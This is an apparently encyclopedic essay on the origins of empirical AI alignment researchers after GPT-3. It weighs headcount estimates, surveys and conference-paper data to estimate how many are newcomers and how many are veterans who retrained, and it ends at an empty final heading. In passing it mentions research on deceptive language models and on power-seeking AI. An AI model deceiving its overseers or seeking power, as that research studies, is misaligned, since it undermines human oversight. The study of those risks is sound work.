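# Where Empirical Alignment Researchers Came From After GPT-3: Newcomers and Retrained Veterans

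## What counts as a newcomer and what counts as a veteran

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, especially as the systems become more capable. Until about 2020, few people worked on it, and much of their work was theoretical. In mid-2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt a wide range of tasks from a written prompt. Over the following years, the field grew several-fold and became mainly experimental. Empirical alignment researchers train, test or inspect actual models instead of relying on theory alone. There is some dispute about where these researchers came from, partly because people count different things.

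### The field before GPT-3

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest organisation in the field, in 2000. He and his colleagues came to specialise in agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised reasoning agents. One of their papers showed how two programs that can read each other's source code might each prove that the other will cooperate. Such work doesn't require a trained model. *A newcomer’s guide to the technical AI safety field* explains this approach partly by the fact that the pioneers started before deep learning took off.

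A few university groups worked on AI safety. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford wrote largely about strategy and long-run risk. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where researchers studied how a machine might infer what people want from how they behave. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe".

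Small teams at OpenAI and DeepMind ran most of the experiments. In *What just happened?*, a critical history of this work, Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, dates the turn towards experiment to around OpenAI's founding in 2015. By 2018 researchers had proposed three ways to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to check directly: Paul Christiano's iterated amplification, Geoffrey Irving's debate and Jan Leike's recursive reward modelling. Ngo writes that in practice these researchers spent their time on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's outputs and training then rewards the kind they preferred. Early versions taught agents simple behaviours in toy environments, and researchers then applied the method to language models.

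In their *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* of December 2020, Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel tried to catalogue research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI). They listed 17 organisations that explicitly focused, at least in part, on TAI safety, several of which worked on policy or strategy and did not build anything. They found 73 formally written technical papers from all 17 for 2019.

### What GPT-3 changed

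GPT-3 mattered for alignment research. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and it learned by predicting the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing.

One was access to models. OpenAI began offering GPT-3 over the internet in June 2020, so researchers who could never have paid to train such a model could send it questions and study the answers. Later, models that anyone could download let people study the internals as well. Access has never been equal, though. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models, although some company employees report little more access than academics.

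The other was subject matter. Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, recalls that even the idea of giving an AI an instruction in plain language used to confuse machine learning researchers, who expected a system's goals to come from a reward function. With GPT-3, anyone could type an instruction and see whether the model followed it, and often it did not, at least without skilled prompting. Krueger writes in his memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, that this gap between what the models could do and what they did made the alignment problem obvious to the rest of the field.

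Closing the gap also had commercial value. OpenAI's InstructGPT project applied human feedback to GPT-3, and its raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Machine learning researchers notice when an alignment method helps users more than a hundredfold increase in scale does, whatever they think about the long-term risks.

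### Three explanations for the growth

Krueger's memoir is the plainest statement of the view that alignment grew through an influx from machine learning. He writes that the wider machine learning field took an interest because of "the practical utility of alignment methods for large language models". He dates the surge from 2020 and remembers a phase in which students wanted to work on alignment while their professors told them not to waste their time. But he adds that most of the researchers who arrived then were not seriously engaged with the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. From 2021, and more so in 2022, AI professors with careers as long as his own, or longer, came to him frightened and asked what they should do. The influx he describes therefore included people who wanted to make language models work as well as people who had begun to worry that the models were too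 capable. He is reporting conversations and gives no counts.

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, from December 2024, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who favours theory, complains that most of the field works on easy problems, and he blames fellowships and communities. "The main problem, according to me, is the EA recruiting pipeline," he writes. EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. As Wentworth understands it, the movement's university clubs had been the main way into alignment work for some years, and they drew in fairly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. He wants the field to recruit physicists instead, so he has a reason to stress how ordinary the entrants are, and his account, too, is an impression.

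There is some harder evidence that this route became popular. Transformer reported that applications to MATS, a large independent fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. That figure measures interest in entering the field but is a poor guide to how many people did, since by then MATS was rejecting nearly as large a share of applicants as Harvard.

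The remaining explanation is that longtime safety researchers retrained and took up experiments. Nobody seems to have used it to explain the headcount. Ngo comes closest in *What just happened?*, where he describes a "partial paradigm shift towards a more pragmatic and empirical approach" and names Christiano's writings as the main arguments that changed the community's outlook. His claim is about people already in the field changing what they did, and it concerns the years before GPT-3 at least as much as the years after.

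### The definitions

To test these explanations one needs fixed terms. The dividing line is the appearance of GPT-3 in mid-2020.

- A *newcomer* began safety-motivated AI research after that date, whatever their earlier career. Corm, a former quantitative trader who recounts learning the subject "from a cold start" in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, is a clear case.
- An *ML-trained newcomer* is a newcomer who already had research or engineering experience in machine learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the main people behind the first GPT model, took up alignment research only later. Ngo thinks a talk about situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, did much to bring him over.
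- A *veteran* was already doing safety-motivated AI research before mid-2020. Yudkowsky is the obvious example.
- A *converted veteran* worked mainly on theory or strategy before mid-2020 and later moved mainly to experiments. Evan Hubinger led a theoretical paper in 2019 on how a trained system might acquire goals of its own, and afterwards ran experiments on deceptive language models at Anthropic.
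- A *continuing veteran* was already doing experiments before mid-2020 and went on doing them, as Leike did when he left DeepMind for OpenAI in 2021.

To count as a veteran, someone must have already done research on alignment, beyond being concerned about it. According to a 2017 journal entry quoted by a commenter under an earlier instalment of *What just happened?*, Sutskever insisted that OpenAI should not build artificial general intelligence before making it act in people's best interests. Despite this early concern, he counts as a newcomer because he was building capable models at the time rather than studying how to align them.

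A person counts as "safety-motivated" if they took up the work to make AI systems safer. They need not believe in extinction or any other particular catastrophe, since requiring that belief would exclude much of the influx that Krueger describes.

### One person can fit all three explanations

Wentworth illustrates his argument with two invented researchers, Alice and Bob, who enter MATS or a similar programme straight after a computer science degree. Suppose that Bob's degree included a good deal of machine learning, and that his mentor is a former MIRI theorist who now runs experiments. Sorting researchers by training would place Bob in the influx from machine learning, while sorting them by entry route would place him under fellowships. His mentor is evidence for retraining. All three explanations can be true together, because training, entry route and date of entry are separate variables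 and each explanation concerns a different one.

Published papers rarely record how a researcher entered the field, what they had studied before and when they began. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, for example, note that they did their study of automated alignment research during the Anthropic Fellows Program, a placement scheme run by the AI company Anthropic. This tells a reader their route into the field, but not what they had studied or when they began.

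### Headcount, growth and influence

The question "Where did the field come from?" can mean at least three things, and a person can be right about one and wrong about the others.

Asking where empirical alignment researchers came from can mean asking what share of today's researchers are newcomers, and what share of those newcomers had a background in machine learning. It can also mean asking what explains the field's growth. Retraining could explain little of a several-fold expansion, even if every veteran retrained. For example, a hypothetical field might have 100 researchers in mid-2020, including 30 experimenters, and later have 500, including 400 experimenters. If all 70 of the early theorists switched to experiments, they would account for only 70 of the 370 additional experimenters, or 19%. They would account for none of the growth in the field as a whole, because the 2020 figure already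 included them.

How much a program grew the field also depends on what its participants would have done without it (the counterfactual), which can't be determined from a list of alumni. A fellowship that trained 50 researchers added 50 to the field only if none of them would have found another way in.

Influence differs from headcount because a few people can decide what hundreds work on. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the surge in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out what computations happen inside a model) to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". One commenter on Ngo's *What just happened?* likewise blames the distortions in the field on its having had one major funder, Open Philanthropy. If they are right, the typical newcomer's background explains little about the field's choice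 of topics, and a few veterans in senior posts could have influence out of proportion to their number.

Wentworth's account partly conflicts with this. In his example, Alice picks a hard problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for governance work. Bob picks an easy one, produces something tangible and keeps his funding. When this happens across hundreds of entrants, the field drifts towards tractable experiments without anyone at the top having chosen them. Newcomers therefore set the direction through which of them stay. Funders still influence this because they decide which outputs earn a renewal, so the two accounts don't fully conflict. Both come from critics of the field's direction, and neither is based on measurement.

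### How the cut-off date changes the result

Whether Christiano counts as a retrained veteran depends on the cutoff date. He was doing significant alignment research by 2013 and co-wrote several agent foundations papers, then moved to OpenAI and worked on human feedback for some years before GPT-3 came out. With a 2015 cutoff, he counts as a theorist who converted to empirical work, but with a mid-2020 cutoff he doesn't, because he was already an experimenter by then. Since Ngo places the start of the empirical turn around 2015, a mid-2020 cutoff will miss some real conversions and make retraining look rarer than it was over the field's whole history.

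If the line were moved later, to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, everyone who entered through the early fellowships would count as a veteran. So would the worried professors Krueger met in 2021, provided they had started alignment research by then.

The case for mid-2020 rests on the new tool, not on any visible jump in output. Riedel and Deibel found 50 technical papers from their 17 organisations in 2020, down from 73 in 2019. They could not explain the drop and suspected they were missing recent papers. They also found more technical safety posts on blogs and forums, up from 125 to 161 over the same period, but their coverage of these was haphazard.

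### How the definition of safety research changes it

The definition of the field probably matters more than the date. Some counts go by topic. ETO's *How we define AI safety* includes any research on getting AI systems to do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects, whatever the researcher's reasons. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched the literature from 1985 to 2019 for subjects including robustness, interpretability, fairness, privacy and ethics. In their results, "machine learning" appeared as a keyword 3,052 times, and fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms appeared hundreds of times each. Riedel and Deibel's core list, for 2016 to 2020, has about 360 items. On the broad count, thousands of people were doing safety research before GPT-3 and would all be veterans, though most had probably never heard of MIRI.

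Counts of safety researchers after 2020 also depend on who is included. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, filtered the proceedings of twelve conferences by keyword and then with a language model. They found 9,634 authors whose papers fell purely on the safety side. Only 1,233 had written two or more such papers, so about seven in eight had written just one. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 forum essay, accepted an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers and called even that generous. The two counts cover different years and use different units (writing one paper doesn't make someone a full-time researcher), but most of the thirtyfold gap must come from whom each count includes.

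Counting by motive avoids this flood but has its own problem, as an exchange under the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* shows. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, pointed out that Riedel and Deibel had included one robustness paper by Hendrycks, then a doctoral student, but left out another from the same year with four times the citations. He thought the main difference was that the included paper had co-authors at DeepMind, which was on the list of safety organisations. Riedel replied that if anything he would drop both, because he thought such work would exist even if nobody cared about transformative AI. Steinhardt disagreed, and warned that judging motive in practice means judging by institutional brand. His objection is serious because a student with safety motives in an ordinary computer science department is harder to identify than a researcher at MIRI. A motive-based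 count is therefore likely to find too few veterans in universities, and may later record some of them as ML-trained newcomers. Hendrycks, who now runs a safety organisation, could count as either, depending on how one reads his early robustness papers.

Interpretability researchers are also hard to classify. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, a long survey of the field from shortly before GPT-3, lists interpretability and adversarial examples as relevant to alignment but barely covers them, mainly because its author had not been following those areas. People who worked on them in 2019 might have been veterans by topic, by motive, by both or by neither, and finding out would require asking them.

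Some definitions are much narrower. *PSA*, a LessWrong post, contends that almost nobody works on alignment. A commenter objects that the post counts one speculative approach to interpretability but leaves out people who build on current methods and people who make commercial models more honest. By the post's standard, most newcomers since 2020 never entered alignment.

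## How many researchers joined after 2020

Stephen McAleese, who writes about the size of the field on LessWrong and the EA Forum (effective altruism's discussion site), estimated in 2022 that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), he put the figure at about 600. He didn't record when anyone started, so his counts don't directly show how many of the 600 are newcomers. But comparing a headcount for 2020 with one for 2025 gives a rough estimate of the newcomers' share.

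McAleese counts in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their week on safety research add up to one.

### How McAleese made the counts

For the 2022 count, McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excluded topics like AI bias and the safety of self-driving cars. He counted engineers and analysts as researchers. He then listed organisations and estimated the size of each, relying first on staff pages, then on asking people who worked there, then on the authorship of publications, and last on LinkedIn. To include people outside these organisations, he looked up everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, in the previous six months or so, which added about 80 people. His total was 277, with a lower bound of 99 and an upper bound of 558.

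Each entry required a lot of judgement. McAleese first estimated that the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley had 30 researchers. A commenter objected that perhaps only six people there did recognisable alignment research. McAleese went back to CHAI's website, found 40 names, most of them graduate students and interns, and settled on 25. In 2025 he estimated 10 for CHAI, and someone who works there told him the right number was about 18.

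In 2025 McAleese searched for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and then visited their websites himself. He estimated each organisation's FTEs from its team page, LinkedIn and published output, and calls the result "an intuitive guess based on this information". His total was 604 FTEs at 67 active organisations, this time without upper and lower bounds. One commenter noticed that the table listed Apart Research twice, and a version of the post that still has the duplicate gives a total of 620. McAleese also counted about 500 people in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, which gives the figure of 1,100 for the whole field.

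He put each organisation in a single research category. The largest, with 190 FTEs, is a miscellaneous category that he describes as mostly empirical research that isn't purely about language models. Interpretability has 122, evaluations (tests of what models can do and how they behave) have 100, and language model safety has 82. These labels are crude, since all 40 of the researchers he lists at Anthropic count as interpretability even though the company does other safety research. Still, agent foundations accounts for only 8 of the 604, spread over three small groups, and the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center adds 4, so nearly all the technical researchers in the 2025 count are empirical. The count includes some people who may not do research, since MATS (20 FTEs) and the London Initiative for AI Safety (10) mainly train or host other researchers.

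### Did the field double between 2022 and 2025?

The field probably grew by less than McAleese's two totals suggest, because he also found more organisations the second time. Of the 604 FTEs in 2025, about 220 were at organisations on his 2022 technical list, up only slightly from about 200 in 2022. Another 240 or so were at organisations that started in 2023 or later. The remaining 140 were at groups that already existed in 2022 but that he had not listed as technical organisations, such as the Stanford Center for AI Safety and David Bau's interpretability group. Some of their members may have been among the 80 people he found through the Alignment Forum. The rest were missing from the 2022 total, so including them in 2025 makes growth look larger than it was.

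McAleese also plotted the number of organisations and FTEs for every year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to each, which gave growth rates of 24% a year for organisations and 21% for FTEs. The FTE chart uses each organisation's present size for all past years, so it shows Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year the company started.

McAleese's model makes the early field look too big. A commenter who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing what he would have called research on existential risk from AI, compared with roughly 50 in the model. McAleese agreed that his number was too high. He suggested that it might be more realistic to assume each organisation started with one FTE and grew linearly to its present size, though this would be wrong for organisations that grow quickly and then level off.

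McAleese had used a straight-line model of this kind in 2022, which helps explain why the 2022 chart showed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2025 chart showed more than 100 for the same year. Another commenter noticed the discrepancy and suspected that McAleese kept discovering people who had already been in the field for years. The commenter inferred that the latest total might be too low by 50 to 100%. McAleese answered that he had changed the model and included more organisations. The added organisations partly support the commenter's suspicion, as do the 140 FTEs at groups he had missed in 2022.

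### Who is missing

Several readers thought McAleese's estimates for the company teams were too low. He lists 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, but one commenter believed that DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had based his estimates on the companies' research agendas and publications, and had counted only teams working full-time on safety or interpretability. He accepted that he might be underestimating fast-growing companies, and that counting staff who work on safety part of the time could raise the totals considerably.

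The commenter from CHAI objected more broadly that McAleese had, in effect, counted people who work at AI safety organisations. He wrote that many academics do safety research without using that label, and that many Chinese groups were missing from the list. McAleese agreed that he was using staff at these organisations as a proxy for the field. He said he would not count, for example, a researcher who splits their time between new alignment methods and ordinary benchmarking.

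80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, has published estimates that partly address this. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, put the total at about 400 FTEs, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. He thought about three quarters of them did technical research, which is close to McAleese's 300, but the two estimates aren't independent because Hilton used McAleese's list as one of his three inputs. With small changes to the categories, that list gave a mean of 267 technical FTEs. AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, gave 196. An estimate adapted from the researcher Gavin Leech gave 580, about twice McAleese's figure, and was the only one of the three that tried to include a share of relevant academic work. Hilton took the geometric mean of the three numbers (the cube root of their product),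 which is about 312.

Hilton's 400 replaced an earlier 80,000 Hours figure of 300 for everyone working on the problem, technical or not. He says the change reflects a better estimate, not a notable change in the number of researchers. 80,000 Hours still uses 300, but for two different groups. In *AI safety technical research*, it is the number of technical people in 2022. In *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, it is the number of people working on catastrophic risks from AI in any capacity that year, followed by McAleese's 1,100 for 2025. An increase from 300 to 1,100 would mean the field nearly quadrupled in three years. Starting from Hilton's 400, it grew less than threefold, and some of that increase reflects better coverage. 80,000 Hours thinks even 1,100 may be too low and guesses that a few thousand people now work on major AI risks, though not all of them on the risk that AI systems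 will seek power.

Nobody seems to have repeated the field-wide count in 2026, but Olson (2026) roughly estimated how many people AI companies employ on safety in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, gives her estimate as about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000. Mentat puts OpenAI's share at roughly 200. McAleese's figures from six months earlier were 85 people across three of these companies and none at xAI. Hiring alone can't explain a difference that large. Olson's definition of a safety role is unclear, and if it includes policy staff or the people who deal with abusive users, her number is too high for present purposes. But it supports the readers who thought McAleese's company figures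 were too low.

### Calculating the share of newcomers

Let N₀ be the number of researchers in mid-2020, N₁ the number in 2025, and r the fraction of the 2020 researchers who were still in the field in 2025. Then rN₀ of the 2025 researchers are veterans. Everyone else must have arrived in between, so:

newcomers' share = 1 − rN₀/N₁

McAleese gives 604 for N₁. The simplest way to estimate N₀ is to project that number back five years at his fitted growth rate of 21%, which gives 604/1.21⁵, or about 233. If all 233 stayed (r = 1), newcomers make up 1 − 233/604, or 61%, of the 2025 field. If only 70% stayed, newcomers make up 73%. Nobody has measured r for the whole field, and 0.7 is an assumption that corresponds to about 7% of the remaining 2020 researchers leaving each year.

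The figure of 233 is probably too high. The fitted curve averages a slow decade before 2020 with a much faster period afterwards, so it understates recent growth. The organisations in McAleese's table that existed by 2020 total only 154 FTEs, even at the current sizes he lists. Growing from 154 to 604 in five years requires growth of 31% a year. If each of those organisations started with one person and grew linearly, as McAleese suggested in his reply, they had about 80 FTEs in total in 2020. His 2022 post cites a Vox article that put the number of full-time technical researchers in 2020 at about 50.

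The table below shows what each of these starting points implies. The last column covers retrained veterans and depends on a further assumption, explained after the table.

| Basis for the 2020 headcount | N₀ | Newcomers if all veterans stayed | Newcomers if 70% stayed | Converted veterans if 70% stayed and 30% of those converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's fitted curve, run back five years | 233 | 61% | 73% | 8% |
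| Organisations that existed by 2020, at present size | 154 | 75% | 82% | 5% |
| The same organisations with straight-line growth | 80 | 87% | 91% | 3% |
| The Vox figure | 50 | 92% | 94% | 2% |

The two middle rows seem the most believable, which would put newcomers at between 75% and 91% of the field. McAleese's table allows a cruder check that doesn't need a headcount for 2020. In it, 470 of the 604 FTEs, or 78%, work at organisations that started after 2020. This only approximates the share of newcomers, because veterans founded or joined some of these organisations (Hubinger went to Anthropic, for instance) and newcomers also joined older ones. These two errors work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size.

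### Which mistakes would change the answer

The newcomers' share depends only on the ratio of N₀ to N₁, so an error that affects both years in the same proportion doesn't change it. If the commenter who suspected an undercount was right, and the true number of researchers was double McAleese's figure in both 2020 and 2025, the share would be the same.

Other mistakes affect one year more than the other. Using organisations' present sizes for 2020 inflates only N₀, while missing recent recruits makes N₁ too small. Correcting either mistake raises the share of newcomers. For example, replacing McAleese's 85 people with all 373 in Olson's count would raise N₁ to 892. With N₀ left at 233, newcomers would be at least 74% of the field instead of 61%. Some of the missing company staff will have been at OpenAI or DeepMind in 2020, so the true correction is smaller.

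The share would be lower if the count missed people who have been there all along. Suppose McAleese left out 100 university researchers who were working on safety in 2020 and still are. Including them adds 100 to both N₀ and N₁, which lowers the first figure in the table from 61% to 53%. This is a realistic worry because counts based on organisations and motives tend to overlook veterans in ordinary computer science departments. Hilton's academic method suggests that there could be a few hundred such people, although it doesn't show when they started.

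Counting in FTEs causes a related problem. A professor who spent a quarter of their time on safety in 2020 and all of it in 2025 adds 0.25 to N₀ and 1 to N₁. The formula then counts the 0.75 increase as a newcomer, even though it comes from an existing researcher spending more time on safety.

Veterans would outnumber newcomers only if more than 302 of the 604 researchers were already in the field in 2020. If 30% of the 2020 researchers have since left, the field would have needed more than 431 researchers that year. Contemporary estimates are far lower. Vox gave a figure of 50 for 2020, and McAleese cites a presentation that put the number of technical researchers at under 100 in 2021. Only a very large hidden population of academics could close the gap, and if that population has also grown, it includes newcomers too.

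### How many could be converted veterans?

Estimating the number of converted veterans also requires c, the fraction of remaining veterans who moved from theory or strategy to experiments. Converted veterans then make up crN₀/N₁ of the 2025 field. The last column of the table assumes that c is 0.3, only as an illustration. This gives about 49 people, or 8% of the total, on the highest estimate of the 2020 field, and about 17 people with straight-line growth.

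McAleese's table gives a weak clue about the real value. Among the organisations that existed by 2020, he classes MIRI and CORAL as agent foundations, with 12 FTEs between them. Adding the Future of Humanity Institute, which wrote largely about strategy, brings the total to 22 of the 154, or 14%. If all 22 had switched to experiments and stayed in the field, they would be about 4% of the 2025 total. The pool of potential converts was larger than 22, because McAleese labels whole organisations and so leaves out theorists who worked at CHAI, OpenAI or DeepMind. His data can't be used to work out how much larger.

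The upper limit is firmer. If c were 1, every remaining veteran would be a convert, with no continuing veterans such as Leike. Even then, converts would be only 13% of the 2025 field, assuming there were 80 researchers in 2020 and none left. For converts to make up a quarter of the field, about 151 veterans would have to have stayed and changed the kind of work they did. That is about two thirds of the 233 implied by the fitted curve, or nearly all of the 154 at organisations that existed by 2020.

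## What surveys and author records show about experience and training

Estimating the newcomers' share from headcounts requires a guess at how many researchers there were in 2020, which surveys avoid by asking researchers how long they have been in the field. In early 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company with an alignment research programme, posted a questionnaire on the LessWrong forum, and about 125 people filled it in. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report that most respondents were under 30. Roughly 40% had been involved in alignment for two years or more, and 18% said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation.

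### How many respondents arrived after GPT-3

If 40% of respondents had been involved for at least two years, about 60% were newcomers who arrived after early 2022, well over a year after GPT-3 came out. The other 40% are a mixture, because "two years or more" covers people who started in late 2021 as well as people who started in 2005. From this figure alone, newcomers could make up anywhere between 60% and 100% of respondents.

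Roughly 25% of respondents had entered the field in the past year, 35% in the year before that, and 40% earlier. GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, about 3.7 years before the survey, so estimating how many respondents were already in the field by then requires extrapolation. If the share with at least *t* years in the field shrinks by the same factor each year, that factor must be √0.4, or about 0.63, for the share to reach 40% after two years. On this assumption, the share after 3.7 years is 0.63 to the power of 3.7, or about 18%, which makes 18% of respondents veterans and 82% newcomers. The share actually fell faster between the first and second years, from about 75% to 40%. If it kept falling at that rate, newcomers would make up 86%. Both estimates are within the 75% to 91% range from the more believable headcounts.

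People can also get involved before they start doing research. Someone who read the forums in 2019 but began research in 2022 is still a newcomer, which is one reason to treat 60% as a minimum.

Most respondents were under 30 in early 2024, so they were at most 26 when GPT-3 appeared. They can't have had long careers in machine learning by then, although some could have finished a master's degree or started a doctorate. At least among the people this survey reached, the typical newcomer was not a senior machine learning researcher who switched fields.

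### Who answered, and who didn't

AE Studio set no real requirements for taking part in its *Survey for alignment researchers!* When a reader asked whether someone who had only taken an introductory course counted as an alignment researcher, AE Studio replied that the form would ask about this and that anyone "associated with alignment" should go ahead. For each eligible response, the company gave $40 to a safety organisation of the respondent's choice. One respondent, who wasn't sure they had done enough to be called an alignment researcher, later said they had filled in the form because somebody promoted it on the Slack channel of AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money at the time.

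The donations suggest that other respondents were in a similar position. Of the 93 donations that Berg and colleagues made, worth $3,720 in total, 37 ($1,480) went to AI Safety Camp and 26 went to MATS. About two thirds therefore went to two programmes that train people entering the field. However, only 7 respondents said they were involved with the camp, and veterans may well want to support training.

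In the survey, 40% of respondents had at least two years' experience, a smaller share than the field's growth rate implies. If the field was growing by 21% to 31% a year, as the headcounts suggest, and nobody left, the share should have been between 58% and 68%. High turnover could explain the gap, but only if 17% to 23% of researchers left every year, far more than the roughly 7% assumed earlier. Growth just before the survey may also have been faster than the long-run average. The most likely explanation is probably that the survey reached too many recent arrivals.

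Recruiting on a forum can also skew the result the other way. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment*, based on 22 responses in 2022, reports that about half of the researchers shared their work mainly on the Alignment Forum. Researchers who publish at conferences and don't read LessWrong probably never saw AE Studio's post. Many people who came from machine learning after GPT-3 fit that description, so AE Studio's survey may miss a group of newcomers. This affects the results on newcomers' backgrounds more than their total share, since the missing people are disproportionately ML-trained.

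Respondents' organisations also raise doubts about how experienced the sample was. Someone who abandoned the questionnaire partway through guessed that it had attracted a junior group, and that the 18% who led organisations were running small or informal ones. AE Studio reasonably answered that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work, and pointed to the list of employers, which includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research, a nonprofit safety lab. The list doesn't include Google DeepMind, MIRI or CHAI, where one would expect to find many veterans. But respondents could withhold their employer's name, so this is only weak evidence that nobody from those organisations took part.

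If all of the 40% were veterans, response bias could hide a veteran majority if newcomers were only one and a half times as likely as veterans to respond. If closer to 18% of respondents were veterans, newcomers would need to have been about four and a half times as likely to respond, which is hard to believe even with the Slack channel.

AE Studio has published the anonymised replies and its analysis code in a repository called *alignment survey dashboard*, so anyone can filter the replies. Its own breakdowns split respondents at six months, one year and two years of experience, none of which is close to mid-2020. Berg and colleagues describe questions about demographics, community involvement and current role, followed by long sets on personality and opinions. They asked whether alignment research requires an engineering-style background, but they don't mention asking respondents whether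 they had one.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, most of them recruited through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI. The respondents had spent an average of 4.44 years in safety or ethics research. Of the 93, 63 (68%) had spent five years or fewer, which means they began in about 2021 or later.

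This sample probably leans towards experienced people. Bo and colleagues contacted conference attendees who had published at least one paper or held a senior position, and 71% of those who took part worked in academia. About two thirds of participants still had five years of experience or less, which makes the AE Studio result more credible because the two surveys have roughly opposite biases. However, only 32 of the 93 did mainly technical work, and the average also includes the rest, who studied governance, social effects or moral questions.

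Bo and colleagues also interviewed 17 of the researchers and listed each one's experience. The six technical interviewees had one, one, two, two, three and nine years, while the other eleven averaged about 5.6. Six people are far too few to generalise from, and these six volunteered to talk about research with human subjects, which few technical researchers do. Still, the interviews give no reason to think that technical researchers are the more experienced group in the field.

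Bo and colleagues found that 68% of respondents had a PhD or were working towards one, but this figure doesn't distinguish a PhD in philosophy from one in machine learning.

*Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, comes closer to recording respondents' training. Their main areas of expertise were mostly machine learning and computer science, about half held academic positions, and the most common level of experience was five to ten years. But those years count experience in the respondent's main area of expertise, so an ML-trained newcomer who had trained neural networks for eight years and taken up safety the previous spring would fall in the same band as a veteran who had worked on safety for all eight years.

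### What conference papers add

Conference proceedings cover far more people than any of these surveys. Roytburg and Miller filtered 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They first used a crude keyword search, whose safety terms wrongly flagged 41% of the unrelated papers in a hand-labelled test set. The search left 11,831 papers, which the language model then cut to 6,442.

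Those papers have 20,690 authors, of whom 4,564, or 22%, wrote more than one. Among the purely safety authors, the share was only 13%. Most people seem to work in the field only briefly. For example, a doctoral student might run some experiments for a colleague's robustness paper and then go back to their own subject.

The 13% repeat rate exaggerates how many authors pass through the field, because Roytburg and Miller count authors as purely safety only if none of their papers matched an ethics term. Those terms include "transparency" and "misinformation", which safety researchers also use, and each further paper is another chance to match one. Prolific authors therefore tend to end up in the mixed category, where 2,328 of 3,792 authors (61%) wrote at least two papers. In the two categories combined, 3,561 of 13,426 authors (27%) wrote at least two, so nearly three quarters still appear only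 once.

Many of those single-paper authors may have started recently. In a separate count, a language model classified every paper accepted at three of the largest machine learning conferences by its title and abstract, and identified 26 safety papers in 2020 and 744 in 2025. Someone whose first safety paper came out in 2025 has had little time to publish a second. Roytburg and Miller's data also exclude the 2025 editions of two of those three conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Researchers would need to follow the same authors for several more years to distinguish those who left from those who had just arrived.

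The proceedings also can't show when anyone entered the field, because they start in 2020 and every veteran in them first appears in that year or later. Hubinger's 2019 theoretical paper is too early to be included, and if his first paper at one of the twelve conferences had appeared in 2024, he would look like a 2024 entrant. The proceedings leave out forum posts, preprints and company reports, which account for a good deal of veterans' early work.

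A first appearance in one database is weak evidence that someone is new. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026), a study of authors across computer science, gives an idea of how large the error can be. It covers people who posted their first computer science paper to the preprint server arXiv in 2024. Some looked completely new because they had no earlier preprints in any subject. But over two fifths of those the researchers could match to DBLP, a bibliography of published computer science, already had publications listed there.

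The same study sorted 2024's entrants by what they had published before. Of the 26,104 who came from outside computer science, about 40% had written on life sciences or medicine and 35% on engineering. Nobody seems to have done this for alignment. It would mean checking whether each new safety author had earlier papers in machine learning, in another field such as physics, or none at all.

A researcher's motive is even harder to infer from a paper. Roytburg and Miller instructed their language model to classify papers by topic, and their example of a safety paper was one presenting a new method for making language models produce less harmful content. A researcher worried about extinction might write that paper, but so might an engineer whose employer wants to avoid an embarrassing chatbot, and only the researcher would be safety-motivated.

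The count of safety papers at the three machine learning conferences also included a search of affiliations and acknowledgements for links to safety organisations, training programmes and funders. The search found such links in 5 of 9 safety papers in 2019 and 150 of 954, or 16%, in 2026. It missed some links, perhaps a tenth of the affiliations, but far too few to change the overall pattern. Most of the growth in conference papers on safety has come from outside the dedicated safety field, probably from machine learning researchers in ordinary university departments and companies. This is good, though indirect, evidence for Krueger's account of an influx from machine learning, at least if one classifies people by what they write about. It is unknown how many of them took up the topic to make AI safer.

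### The shift away from theory

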